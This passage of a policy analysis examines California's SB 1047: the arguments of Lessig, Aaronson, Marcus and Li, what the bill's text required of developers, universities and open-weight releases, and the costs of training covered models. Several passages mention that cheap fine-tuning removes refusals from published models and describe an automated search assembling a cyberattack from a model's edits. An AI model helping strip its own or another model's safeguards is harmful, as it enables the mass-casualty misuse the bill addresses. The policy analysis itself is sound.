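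Bengio expected the bill to encourage research on AI safety in particular. He agreed with Li that AI needed a "moonshot mentality", but added that a moonshot needs rigorous safety protocols. He also hoped for "additional key amendments" to address industry's main concerns. The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved amendments the same day.

### Lessig on liability and open-source models

Lessig wrote in *The Nation* on August 30, when the bill's text was final. He was answering members of Congress who had written to Wiener with objections that overlapped with Li's. They had said that open models let smaller organizations, "including universities", build on advanced AI, and that the bill would reduce this by making original developers liable for misuse. Lessig accepted the point about open models as "true enough" but called the claim about the bill wrong.

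Lessig argued that misuse alone would not make a developer liable. Developers would have to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, which he described as the ordinary duty everyone else already bears. Open-source programmers have long used licences to disclaim responsibility for economic losses their software causes, and Lessig thought this might well make sense for ordinary losses. But software licences do not bind tort law, which governs claims for injury and damage, and he saw no good reason to exempt software developers from it when the harm was mass casualties.

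The members of Congress had also argued, much as Li had, that nobody would build a product on a model that its developer could shut down. Lessig replied that the bill required developers only to be able to shut down their own software, not to do so at any particular time. He added that the duty covered models "controlled by" the developer, so it did not apply to code that others had adopted, unless those others were themselves developers of covered models. And if a runaway model were causing a catastrophe, he argued, even a business that depended on it should want somebody to stop it.

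He also argued that a shutdown capability, which he compared to a circuit breaker, could make open models more attractive. A company can be sued for building a product on an unreasonably dangerous component, so it might prefer a component that someone can shut down. This argument is hard to reconcile with his third answer, because if the shutdown does not reach copies that other companies run, it cannot protect those companies from the harm their copies do. The argument works for a model that the developer still hosts, or for one whose users have agreed to let the developer stop it.

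Lessig also addressed a federal report that had advised the government not to restrict access to models whose weights were already widely available. He agreed with the advice and wrote that nothing in SB 1047 would restrict access, because the bill only required safety protocols. He did not mention the provision that barred developers from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

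Aaronson was more direct about the possibility that fear of liability would stop a company from publishing a model. He imagined a company whose tests show that its model can help almost anyone start a pandemic. The company trains the model to refuse such requests, then publishes the weights. Someone else uses a day of computing to remove the refusals and publishes the result, and a third person uses it to kill ten million people. Aaronson thought the first two were guilty of something like reckless endangerment. If fear of liability stopped the company from publishing, he wrote, that would be "not an unintended byproduct but the intended effect". He considered the rules on derivative models essential to the bill because experience had shown that fine-tuning easily removes a model's safeguards.

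Aaronson was responding to two commenters, Nick Moran and Aaron Roth, who doubted that developers could meet the rules on derivatives. Roth asked how a developer could evaluate every model that someone might produce with $9.9 million of fine-tuning, just under the bill's limit. Moran pointed out that copies modified without fine-tuning and copies combined with other software also counted as derivatives, with no spending limit. He gave the example of a harmless code-writing model inside an automated search program. The model proposes small, innocent edits, and the program keeps those that bring the code closer to a working cyberattack. Moran did not see how a developer could test for this without keeping the weights private, and concluded that the bill effectively outlawed open release of covered models unless courts ignored the requirement.

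Aaronson's pandemic example does not address the problem in Moran's, because the company in Aaronson's example knows from its own tests that the model is dangerous and can decide not to publish it. In Moran's example, the tests find nothing wrong, and the danger comes from software that may not exist yet. How much this matters depends on what a court would consider reasonable care by a developer that could not have foreseen the combination of the model and that software.

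### Marcus's open letter and the statements of September

Marcus quoted the four professors' line about sandwich shops in his letter to Li, so he wrote it after their letter came out. He told her that SB 1047 required "reasonable safeguards" against specific, very serious harms, and did not require developers to predict every use of a model or eliminate the risk. He agreed with Bengio about the kill switch, but qualified his reading with "as I understand the latest version".

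Marcus was the only one of these supporters who responded to Li's claim that the bill would hurt academia, and he did so briefly. He grouped academia with "little tech" and said Li had not made clear that much of the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. He wrote that companies that can afford that "are not exactly 'little-tech'". Apart from his comment on the kill switch, he did not address her concerns about future academic models and the open models that academics use.

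Marcus mainly added the complaint that Li had proposed nothing to prevent the disasters that the bill addressed. He supported SB 1047 partly because he saw no other serious proposal, and said he would welcome discussion of alternatives. His argument is a reason not to judge the bill against an ideal law, but it does not show that the bill would leave research unharmed. Someone who thinks these risks are remote could also reply that no law is needed yet.

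In early September, Lessig joined a group of academics in another statement of support. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, they admitted that the bill did not address every risk but called it a "solid step forward". This partly answers the complaint by Li and the members of Congress that the bill ignored harms such as deepfakes. Lessig had answered that complaint at more length in *The Nation*, where he compared it to rejecting a wildfire bill because it does not deal with floods. He also wrote that Californian legislators had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year, many about the risks that SB 1047 left out.

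After the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action said in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that over 70 academic researchers had supported the bill.

A separate September statement from around 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies addresses a factual dispute more directly. Hinton signed it as a former Google researcher. The signers said that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harms. The University of California group had called the assessment of AI capabilities unscientific. The two positions are partly compatible, because a company can run useful tests that are still far from reliable. The employees had the advantage of having worked inside such companies, but Axios quotes no test results from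 them.

### The factual claims on both sides

The table lists the main claims that evidence could help settle. It leaves out value judgements, such as whether a law on catastrophes should also deal with deepfakes.

| Claim | Who made it | Evidence they cited | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developers are liable when others misuse their models | Li | None | The bill's wording on reasonable care and penalties |
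| Misuse alone does not make a developer liable | Lessig | The bill's wording | The same wording; court decisions on negligence |
| The kill switch would discourage people from building on open models | Li | None | The definition of shutdown; surveys of programmers |
| The shutdown duty covers only models under the developer's control | Bengio, Marcus, Lessig | Lessig quoted the words "controlled by" | The definition of shutdown |
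| A shutdown capability makes open models more attractive to businesses | Lessig | An analogy with circuit breakers | How businesses choose the models they build on |
| Developers would release fewer open models | University of California group, Jain, Gonzalez | None from Jain or Gonzalez; CalChamber reports none from the group | Developers' decisions under similar laws |
| Universities need open models for research and teaching | Li | None | Counts of the models that academic papers use |
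| Academic models would cross the threshold if public investment grew | Li | None | Training costs; university computing budgets |
| Academic models would soon cross it because of advances in computing | Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Expected progress in computing | Trends in computing prices and in the size of academic models |
| The bill covers only models that cost over $100 million | Bengio and colleagues | The bill's threshold | The bill's wording, including the rule on fine-tuning; estimates of training costs |
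| Large developers had already promised many of the same measures | Bengio and colleagues, Bengio, Marcus | Commitments to the White House and in Seoul | A comparison of those commitments with the bill |
| Europe and China regulate AI more strictly | Bengio and colleagues | No law named | A comparison of the laws |
| Startups would leave California | Rao | None | Company moves after comparable state laws |
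| Large companies would not leave the Californian market | Bengio and colleagues | The bill's reach; the size of California's economy | Companies' conduct after comparable laws |
| Safety checks would raise public confidence in AI | Bengio and colleagues, Bengio | None | Polls before and after similar laws |
| Legal duties would level competition | Bengio | None | Compliance costs for companies of different sizes |
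| The bill would strengthen the largest companies | Recht | None | Compliance costs; market shares after similar laws |
| Assessment of AI capabilities is unscientific | University of California group | None that CalChamber reports | Studies of how reliably tests detect what a model can do |
| Companies can feasibly test for severe harms | AI company employees, including Hinton | None that Axios quotes | The same studies; companies' own test records |
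| Fine-tuning easily removes a model's safeguards | Aaronson | Past experience, with no study named | Fine-tuning experiments on open models |
| AI systems that could cause catastrophes face fewer regulations than sandwich shops | Bengio and colleagues | None | A count of the rules that apply to each |

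## What the bill's wording shows about universities and open-weight models

Some of the disputed claims are about what SB 1047 required, so assessing them doesn't require a forecast. Li and the four professors wrote while the July 3 text was current. That text's wording on shutdown and modified copies came from the June 20 amendments. Lessig wrote about the final text, which is more relevant to what the bill would have done to universities.

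### The kill switch

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection drafted the June 20 definition of a full shutdown. That definition placed the words "controlled by a developer" after covered model derivatives but not after "a covered model". The Legislature's enrolled text places them after both.

If a company publishes the weights of a covered model and a programmer downloads them, the enrolled text does not require the company to be able to shut down the programmer's copy, because the company does not control it. Under the June 20 text, the requirement depended on whether the copy was "a covered model" or a derivative. Brookings accused the bill's opponents of misrepresenting it in several ways, but found it "more ambiguous" whether Li had done so on this point.

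The bill's literal wording partly supports Li. A downloaded copy of a model fits the definition of a covered model, just as the company's own copy does. The drafters limited one item to what the developer controlled but put no such limit on the item before it, and courts often assume that such differences are deliberate. The committee had also deleted the June 5 exception for openly licensed models, which had been their clearest protection. A summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, which follows media law for the Council of Europe, likewise listed "a covered model" without mentioning control.

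The case against Li starts from the definition of a derivative, which included "an unmodified copy of a covered model". The programmer's download was therefore a derivative, and the duty applied only if the developer controlled it. Reading "a covered model" to include exact copies would also, oddly, have required a company to have a switch for an exact copy but not for a slightly altered one. That reading would not have helped Li much anyway, because she was worried about people who build on models, and copies that were modified or combined with other software were derivatives too.

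The committee's staff explained that developers needed shutdown capabilities only for models "they themselves control", and could build those capabilities into the hardware instead of the model. Wiener accepted the amendments as "outlined in the analysis", according to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters. A court that found the wording unclear could have used that analysis as evidence of what the legislature meant.

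The narrower reading was therefore the better one on August 6, but supporters of the bill overstated how obvious it was. On August 11, Wiener (2024) told Representative Zoe Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the bill "is clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. The legislature added the missing words within two weeks. Brookings also overstated the text's clarity when it wrote that the versions before June 20 unambiguously required developer control. That is true of the June 5 text at most, because earlier drafts referred to computers controlled by "a person".

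Even the final text does not define control. Wiener's word, "possession", would exclude any copy on someone else's machines. But a company might license its weights to a hospital under a negotiated contract that lets the company inspect the hospital's system and order the hospital to stop using the model. The company would arguably control that copy without possessing it. Ordinary open-weight releases don't raise this problem because the developer has no practical way to stop anyone from using the model.

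Some ways of interrupting a researcher's work remained in the final bill:

- Someone who used a model on the developer's own servers could lose access in a shutdown. Companies can already withdraw such models whenever they like. The enrolled text told developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure before a shutdown, but did not mention other customers.
- Operators of large computing clusters had to be able to cut off machines that a customer was using "to train or operate models", if the customer used enough computing to train a covered model. A research group working on that scale could lose its rented machines, though it would keep any weights it had saved elsewhere.
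- A court could order a developer to take a model down. Foley's summary of the July 3 text lists deletion of the model among the possible orders. The enrolled text does not mention deletion, but allows any relief "that the court deems appropriate". An order against the developer would not erase copies on other people's computers.

Stanford law professor Mark Lemley still objected to the final version. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, he argued that companies releasing open-source code could not track the changes people made to it or ensure that an "off switch" worked. The enrolled definition addresses his objection about the switch but not the one about tracking changes, because some of the bill's other duties extended to copies that the developer did not control.

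### Who answered for a modified copy

The enrolled text limits some duties to copies under the developer's control and leaves others without that limit.

| Duty | Derivatives it covered |
|---|---|
| Security against theft and tampering | Those the developer controlled |
| Full shutdown | Those the developer controlled |
| Reporting safety incidents | Those the developer controlled |
| Testing for unreasonable risk | All |
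| Reasonable care over safeguards | All |
| Reasonable care to make harms traceable to the model | All, "to the extent reasonably possible" |
| No release if an unreasonable risk remains | All |

A company that published its weights therefore had to think beforehand about what strangers might do with them. Li was partly right that the original developer could be liable for someone else's misuse, but only if the developer had also broken one of its own duties, for example by testing carelessly.

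The "reasonable assurance" standard in the June 20 version was tougher, but it still did not impose strict liability (liability regardless of how careful a developer had been). Li's account was incomplete under either version, and Lessig was right about the final one.

The exclusions from critical harm narrowed what a developer had to guard against. Harm did not count if it came from a modified model repeating instructions that an ordinary person could reasonably find in a library book. The June 20 text had a simpler version of this exclusion, but the committee's staff noticed that the "public" information might itself have come from another advanced model. The enrolled text fixed this by requiring a source other than a covered model or derivative. The ordinary-person standard also gave developers less protection when the information existed only in scattered specialist papers.

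For example, the exclusion for models combined with other software would protect a developer if an attacker used its model only to translate the menus of an existing hacking tool, because that contribution is immaterial. It would probably not protect the developer in the case Nick Moran raised on Aaronson's blog, in which an automated search program assembles a cyberattack from a model's innocent-looking edits. The model supplies every edit, so its contribution is hard to call immaterial. The developer would have to argue that it had taken reasonable care and could not have foreseen the search program.

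The enrolled text also counted a harm only if the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model had caused or materially enabled it. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, from the bill's sponsors, expected judges to ask whether the attacker could have done the same harm anyway. That resembles a test the committee had removed in June, which counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. The committee's staff thought the old test might excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed people, because the maker could just as easily have used a knife. The Attorney General could cite that concern in court against a developer who relied on the sponsors' summary.

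The June 20 text had no exclusion for combined software or for harms unconnected to the developer's conduct. LegiPlex's copy of the August 22 text contains both exclusions.

The enrolled text voided any contract term, including a licence disclaimer, that waived a developer's liability for breaking the bill's rules or shifted that liability to users in return for access.

### Cheap fine-tuning and the definition of a derivative

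In July, according to Foley, the bill counted a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations as a derivative, whatever the fine-tuning cost. The enrolled text kept that limit but added the cost test, which, read literally, excludes any copy whose fine-tuning cost $10 million or less.

Few fine-tuned copies would still count under the definition. At 10^18 operations per dollar, $10 million buys 10^25 operations, so the definition would include only fine-tunes using between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations and costing between $10 million and $30 million. Cheaper computing would narrow the range further. At 3 × 10^18 operations per dollar, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $10 million, so no fine-tune could cost more than $10 million without exceeding the limit on operations.

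The modifications that worried the bill's supporters cost far less than this. Brookings reported that committed individuals could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Read literally, the bill would not count a copy modified this way as a derivative unless it qualified in another way.

The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. Most likely, someone copied the cost test from the definition of a covered model, where it protected people who did small amounts of fine-tuning, without noticing its effect on the definition of a derivative.

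A court would have had several ways around the gap. The bill called for a liberal reading that served its purposes. It also counted copies combined with other software as derivatives, and a fine-tuned copy normally runs with other software. The developer's testing procedure for the original model had to assess the risks of later modifications, and the developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of materially enabling a critical harm. A company would have taken a serious risk if it relied on the drafting error to publish weights that it knew a few dollars of fine-tuning would turn into a guide to making weapons.

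### Were universities covered?

The enrolled text has no exemption for research or universities. Brookings wrote that the bill exempted academics, but they avoided its duties only because their models were too small. The June text required operators of computing clusters to charge uniform published prices. Its only concession to academic institutions was to let operators offer them, and noncommercial research, free or discounted access. The enrolled text contains neither provision.

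The bill required a developer to assess its model's risk of critical harm and take reasonable care over safeguards before using the model for anything other than training and evaluation. A private university that had trained a covered model could therefore test it for dangerous abilities without meeting these requirements, but would have to meet them before its biologists used the model to study proteins. The bill also required security measures, a shutdown capability and a written protocol before training began.

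Foley noticed that the July ban on using dangerous models did not mention private or nonprofit use. The August amendments extended the ban to internal use, which made this part of the bill harder on research.

All these duties fell on a "developer", which the bill defined as a "person" who performs the training. Persons included individuals, companies, corporations, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". Private universities such as Stanford and Caltech clearly qualify, but the University of California is harder to classify.

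The word "other" suggests that everything on the list is nongovernmental, which would exclude a public university. Courts also tend to read general words like "person" as excluding the state unless a law indicates otherwise. The drafters named the University of California in the section on CalCompute, so they could have named it here too. However, the university's governing body, the Regents, is legally a corporation, and the list includes corporations. The Attorney General might also have argued that a group of professors were individuals "acting in concert", although employees doing their jobs would normally be acting for the university.

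The better reading is that a public university was not a developer under the bill, though no court ever had to decide. If that reading is right, the University of California faculty and students who opposed the bill had less reason to fear direct regulation than their colleagues at private universities, but they would still have depended on the models that companies chose to publish.

### Four cases

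The table applies the enrolled text to four situations and assumes a price of 10^18 operations per dollar.

| Case | Developer | What the developer owes | What others owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student spends $2,000 fine-tuning a downloaded covered model | The company that trained the original | Testing for later modifications and reasonable care over safeguards, before publishing the original | The student owes nothing under the bill |
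| A university laboratory spends $30 million fine-tuning a covered model | The university, if private; probably nobody, if public | The full set of duties for a new covered model, starting before the fine-tuning | The original company keeps the duties for its own model; a private cluster operator must identify the customer |
| A public consortium trains a $120 million model | The consortium, if it is a nongovernmental body; probably nobody, if a public university does the training | The full set of duties | A private cluster operator must identify the customer; funders and later users owe nothing |
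| A company publishes a covered model's weights | The company | Assessment, test records and safeguards before release; audits and compliance statements afterwards; shutdown only for copies it controls | People who download the model owe nothing unless they cross both fine-tuning thresholds |

The student's $2,000 buys 2 × 10^21 operations, 1/15,000 of the threshold. The student could publish the new version without testing it, though ordinary negligence and criminal law would still apply. Brookings accused the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz of misreading the bill when the firm said that fine-tuning was covered "regardless of training costs". The firm was narrowly right about the summer text, which set the fine-tuning threshold in operations, not dollars. But nobody could reach that threshold on a student's budget, and the final bill's $10 million test removed this basis for the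 complaint.

In the laboratory's case, the committee's staff described responsibility as passing to whoever crossed the fine-tuning threshold. The enrolled text, however, would give the laboratory new duties without necessarily freeing the company from its old ones. As the original developer, the company would have to consider in its protocol whether people could use its model to create another covered model in a dangerous way. A harm could also still count against the company if its own model had materially enabled that harm. If the laboratory belonged to a public university that was not a "person", the new model might have no developer under the bill, a gap the drafters probably did not intend.

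How the bill would apply to the consortium depends largely on what "public" means. The University of California might do the training itself, or several universities might set up a nonprofit corporation with public money. The corporation would count as a person under the bill and therefore as a developer, and for a $120 million model it could face penalties of up to $12 million for a first violation and $36 million for a later one. Federal funding would make little difference, because the bill made an exception only where its requirements strictly conflicted with a federal contract, and only for the use that the contract covered.

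This case tests Li's prediction that the bill would start to regulate academic models if public investment in them grew. The prediction holds for private universities and nonprofit consortia if their models reached both thresholds, which depends on costs. It is doubtful for a public university that trained a model itself.

The company in the last case could lawfully publish its weights, but the bill's main requirement was that it first find out what the model could do. If the company removed the model's safeguards itself and found that the unprotected version gave an attacker no more than an ordinary person could find elsewhere, it would have a strong case for publishing. But if the unprotected version could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, a refusal that anyone can remove for $2.50 would hardly be a reasonable safeguard. Many results would fall between these, and the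 bill did not define how much risk was unreasonable.

The company might also have had to meet some requirements indefinitely. The enrolled text required annual audits with no end date. It also required a compliance statement every year while the model, or any derivatives "controlled by the developer", remained available to customers or the public. A company that hosts its model can take it offline, but one that has published the weights cannot recall them. The phrase "controlled by the developer" seems to limit only the derivatives, so the duty to file statements might have lasted as long as anyone offered the original model. The June definition of shutdown had the same problem, which the legislature corrected there but not here. A court might still have decided that the duty ended when the company stopped distributing the model.

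### Legal uncertainty

Brookings conceded that the bill would make open release harder if a jury thought it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions, but only to the extent that existing negligence law did not already impose a similar standard. That is a good point about the standard of care, but the bill also added audits, penalties and a ban on some releases, and it gave the Attorney General the power to sue. Brookings said the Attorney General could sue only after a critical harm had happened or become imminent, but the bill set no such condition for injunctions. As written, it could have let a court block a release before anyone was hurt.

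A company's lawyers would also have had little to guide them. "Reasonable care" has a long history in other fields, but few if any court decisions apply it to publishing model weights. A court would have considered how a developer's protocol compared with those of developers of "comparably powerful models". If most of those developers kept their weights private, a company that published its weights might have looked careless, even though it could not use safeguards that depend on keeping control of the model.

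Foley's July article shows how cautious legal advice might have been. It told developers who licensed their models to ensure that licensees "cannot retrain the model" to have hazardous capabilities. The bill did not require that much, and nobody who publishes weights can guarantee it, so a company that took such advice literally would never publish a covered model.

Opponents expected this kind of caution. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that they feared companies like Meta would close off their models to reduce their liability. A letter to Assembly speaker Robert Rivas on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats also predicted that the bill would push developers towards closed models. In a statement quoted by THE Journal, the AI Alliance accepted that the bill did not specifically target open source but expected it to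 affect the community "dramatically", citing the shutdown requirement.

The final amendments removed the basis for the AI Alliance's argument about shutdown, but the argument about liability did not depend on a kill switch. A company earns nothing directly from a free download, so it might withhold the weights over even a small risk of a lawsuit. But it might publish them anyway, because an open model attracts developers to its other products and negligence law already exposed it to much of the same risk. The bill's wording does not show which consideration would have mattered more.

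## Training costs and university computing

Two of the disputed claims depend on the price of computing. The four professors wrote that training a covered model was too expensive "for all but the largest startups". Li predicted that the bill would start to regulate universities if public investment in their AI research grew.

### The price of 10^26 operations

The cost of a training run can be estimated by dividing its total operations by the number a chip usefully performs each second, then multiplying the resulting chip time, in hours, by the hourly rent for a chip. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI models, uses this method with the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip in 2024, which is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so a developer might get 40 percent of the peak,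 or about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per hour, they cost about $139 million. The answer changes considerably with the rent and the chip's useful speed:

| Useful operations per second per chip | $1.50 per hour | $2 per hour | $3 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^14 | $139 million | $185 million | $278 million |
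| 4 × 10^14 | $104 million | $139 million | $208 million |
| 5 × 10^14 | $83 million | $111 million | $167 million |

The estimated cost of training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, suggests that the lower figures are realistic. Epoch AI estimates that the training used 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. This assumes rental prices of roughly $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour, and a separate calculation from depreciation and electricity gives the same total. Epoch AI also estimates that the training took about 5 × 10^26 operations, so each 10^26 cost about $98 million, almost exactly the bill's $100 million threshold. These figures are rough because xAI's public statements about its training were often vague.

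In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), eight trade associations and policy groups asked Newsom on August 27, 2024 for a veto. They argued that nobody could easily determine the "average market price" of cloud computing, because large customers negotiate their own prices and discounts. This objection has some merit. At Grok 4's efficiency, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations would cost $93 million at $1.90 per hour and $108 million at $2.20, so the choice between two reasonable prices would decide whether the bill covered it. But the bill required only the developer's own reasonable assessment, and the problem affects only models close to the $100 million threshold.

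### The $10 million figure for fine-tuning

People who discussed the fine-tuning rule often quoted its $10 million cost test. Aaron Roth, for example, asked on Aaronson's blog about $9.9 million of fine-tuning, treating it as the most someone could do without becoming a developer. In practice, the limit was much higher, because fine-tuning made someone a developer only if it also used at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

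At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 21 million chip-hours, which cost about $42 million at $2 per hour. Roth's $9.9 million would pay for less than a quarter of them. At the rounder price of 10^18 operations per dollar, the cost is still $30 million, about three times Roth's figure. The cost test would have mattered only if rental prices had fallen below about 48 cents per chip-hour, or if chips had improved by an equivalent amount.

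This makes the rule more lenient towards universities than the debate suggested, but it makes Roth's question about the original developer harder. Other people could spend about four times as much modifying a model before anyone except the original developer became responsible for the result.

### What leading models cost

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the cost of 41 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. They counted the value that the hardware lost during the final training run, plus electricity. By this measure, the most expensive publicly announced models were OpenAI's GPT-4, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million.

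The bill instead measured training costs at cloud prices. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on cloud prices are about twice as high on average, because the largest developers own their chips or negotiate private deals. Doubling the GPT-4 figure gives about $80 million. However, the average is a poor guide to any one model, and some models may have cost more than $100 million at cloud prices.

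Such a model would still have fallen below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. "No currently existing system would be classified," Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME in June 2024. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) supports his statement, listing xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

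Costs then rose quickly. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of its released models. That was a tenth of the roughly $5 billion the company spent on computing for research and development, most of which went to experiments, generating training data and other research. The bill's cost test covered the computing used to train the model, so a developer's total spending could be many times higher than the amount tested.

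The figures for 2026 are less reliable. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive known run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, or about $400 million in 2023 dollars. At the 2.4-fold annual growth that Cottier and colleagues had found, the figure would have reached about $740 million by then and $1 billion by the start of 2027. The shortfall may be due more to companies withholding information than to lower spending. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much data they used or how long they trained for several of their largest models. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known training run, and the leading models of late 2026 may well have cost more.

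The four professors were therefore right about who could afford to train a covered model from scratch. They even understated their case, because in 2024 the bill would have covered no existing model. It would have covered some later ones. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of about 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If operations had been the only test, the bill might within a few years have applied to many developers well behind the leaders.

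### Cheaper computing and the two tests

The cost test would have prevented much of that. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by about 38 percent (0.14 orders of magnitude) per year. If computing rental prices followed that trend, 10^26 operations that cost $139 million in mid-2024 would cost about $101 million a year later, $62 million at the start of 2027 and $24 million at the start of 2030.

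At that last price, a developer in 2030 would have to use about 4.2 × 10^26 operations to reach the $100 million threshold, and slightly more after the bill's adjustment for inflation. This is an extrapolation. Rents also depend on demand, so a chip shortage could raise them for a while.

A university could cross the threshold only by using more than $100 million of computing. This weakens the warning that Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face gave Wiener in August 2024, that advances in computing would soon bring academic institutions over the threshold. Better chips would make 10^26 operations affordable for more universities by lowering their cost, but the cost would then fall below $100 million. Li's version of the worry depended on larger budgets, so it does not have this flaw.

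The California Legislature's final text valued the computing a developer used at the average cloud price, with no exception for a developer that paid less. Free time on a government supercomputer would count at the market rate. So would time on a university's own machines, which might cost the university about half as much if it used them as efficiently as the companies that Cottier and colleagues studied. A university might therefore meet the $100 million cost test after spending perhaps $50 million on hardware and electricity.

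Some opponents worried about the annual reset of the bill's thresholds for computing operations. In setting them, the Government Operations Agency would have had to consider federal thresholds, the computing used for models already identified as dangerous, and advice from academics, industry and the open-source community. The R Street coalition complained that the bill's guidance to the agency was ambiguous. But the agency could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have limited its power over small developers.

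Lowering the main threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25 would still not have brought a model trained with 10^25 operations under the bill. At $2 per chip-hour and the same efficiency, training that model costs about $14 million, which is below the bill's $100 million minimum. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would have had a much larger effect, exempting every newly trained model that cost less than about $1.4 billion at those prices.

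The agency had more room to tighten the fine-tuning rule. It could have lowered the threshold from 3 × 10^25 operations to about 7 × 10^24, the amount that $10 million buys at the same prices. A laboratory that spent $15 million on fine-tuning a covered model would then have become a developer, whereas the original threshold would have let it spend up to about $42 million without becoming one. This was the most direct way for a regulator to make the bill more likely to cover universities without new legislation, though $15 million is still a very large sum for one academic project.

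The cost test could also exclude dangerous models. If a developer in 2030 could match a dangerous 2025 model for $30 million, the bill would not cover the new model, and the agency could not change that by lowering the threshold for computing operations. The similar-performance test might have covered it, but the legislature deleted that test in June 2024.

### The gap between universities and the threshold

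Academics rarely train the models that attract the most attention. Stanford HAI, Li's institute, counted 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia, along with five joint projects and two from other organizations. The count uses Epoch AI's database, which lists models because they are highly cited, historically significant or technically advanced, so it misses most of the small models that university laboratories train. It also does not measure how much computing those laboratories have. But industry models have the highest training compute in the database, which is consistent with universities being far below the threshold.

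The table shows how large a university's cluster would have to be, assuming each H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second all year. Chip time is valued at $2 per hour.

| Chips devoted to one model | Market value of a year's use | Operations in a year | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.8 million | 1.3 × 10^24 | 79 years |
| 1,000 | $17.5 million | 1.3 × 10^25 | 8 years |
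| 10,000 | $175 million | 1.3 × 10^26 | 9.5 months |
| 30,000 | $526 million | 3.8 × 10^26 | About 3 months |

A university that used 1,000 chips to train one model for a year would fall about $82 million short of the cost threshold and reach an eighth of the required operations. Universities also share their clusters among many groups. If 100 projects divided a 10,000-chip cluster equally, each would have 100 chips, as in the table's first row.

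Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final training run, once experiments and failed attempts are included. For a $139 million run, computing would therefore cost about $167 million to $556 million, excluding staff. In the four models they studied in detail, pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total cost. A university would pay its staff less but would still need a large team.

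Buying the machines would take even more money at the start. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. They assigned only one-twentieth of that to the training run, because the hardware can do other work afterwards. A government that wanted its universities to train covered models could rent the chips or spread the purchase over many projects. Either way, it would have to commit hundreds of millions of dollars and let one project take a very large share of the computing.

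Li was right that enough public money could bring an academic model under the bill, though probably not one that a public university trained itself. A general increase in research funding would not be enough, because even quadrupling the computing available to a laboratory with 1,000 chips would leave it well below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would take something close to the "moonshot" she was asking President Biden for, with much of the money spent on a single model. A public body that could afford this could probably also afford the bill's tests and audits, though it might reasonably prefer to spend the money on research.

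Echelman (2026), in *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers*, reports that some Californian colleges have since started setting up their own data centers and designing products to rival ChatGPT, and that the University of California and the community colleges are discussing an expansion. A college can offer its students a chatbot by running an existing open-weight model, which takes far less computing than training a new one at the scale of Grok 4.

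### CalCompute

SB 1047 was also supposed to help researchers get computing power, through CalCompute. Its opening findings said that the state should make computing accessible to academic researchers and startups as well as large companies.

The bill's final text would have set up only a 14-member consortium to write a framework for the CalCompute cluster, covering its costs, possible funding sources, governance and rules for choosing users. The consortium had to try to place CalCompute within the University of California, which could accept private donations for it. The framework was due by January 1, 2026, but the section would take effect only if the legislature put money for it in a budget. The R Street coalition complained that CalCompute had been "reduced to a mere feasibility study" and might never exist.

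William Wang, the Santa Barbara professor, feared that the bill would divert money from core academic programs. If he had CalCompute in mind, the need for a separate appropriation also weakens his objection. The bill alone took no money from the university's budget and provided no computing.

The veto of SB 1047 ended that version of CalCompute, but a year later the legislature put it into SB 53 in nearly the same words. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025), the bill again creates a 14-member consortium, reserves four seats for universities and national laboratories, and sets a new deadline of January 1, 2027. The members would work unpaid, and the consortium would dissolve once it had delivered its report. This section, too, takes effect only when the legislature provides money. Senator Scott Wiener's office overstated what the law does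 when it wrote in a September 2025 press release, *What They Are Saying*, that the bill "establishes a public cloud compute cluster".

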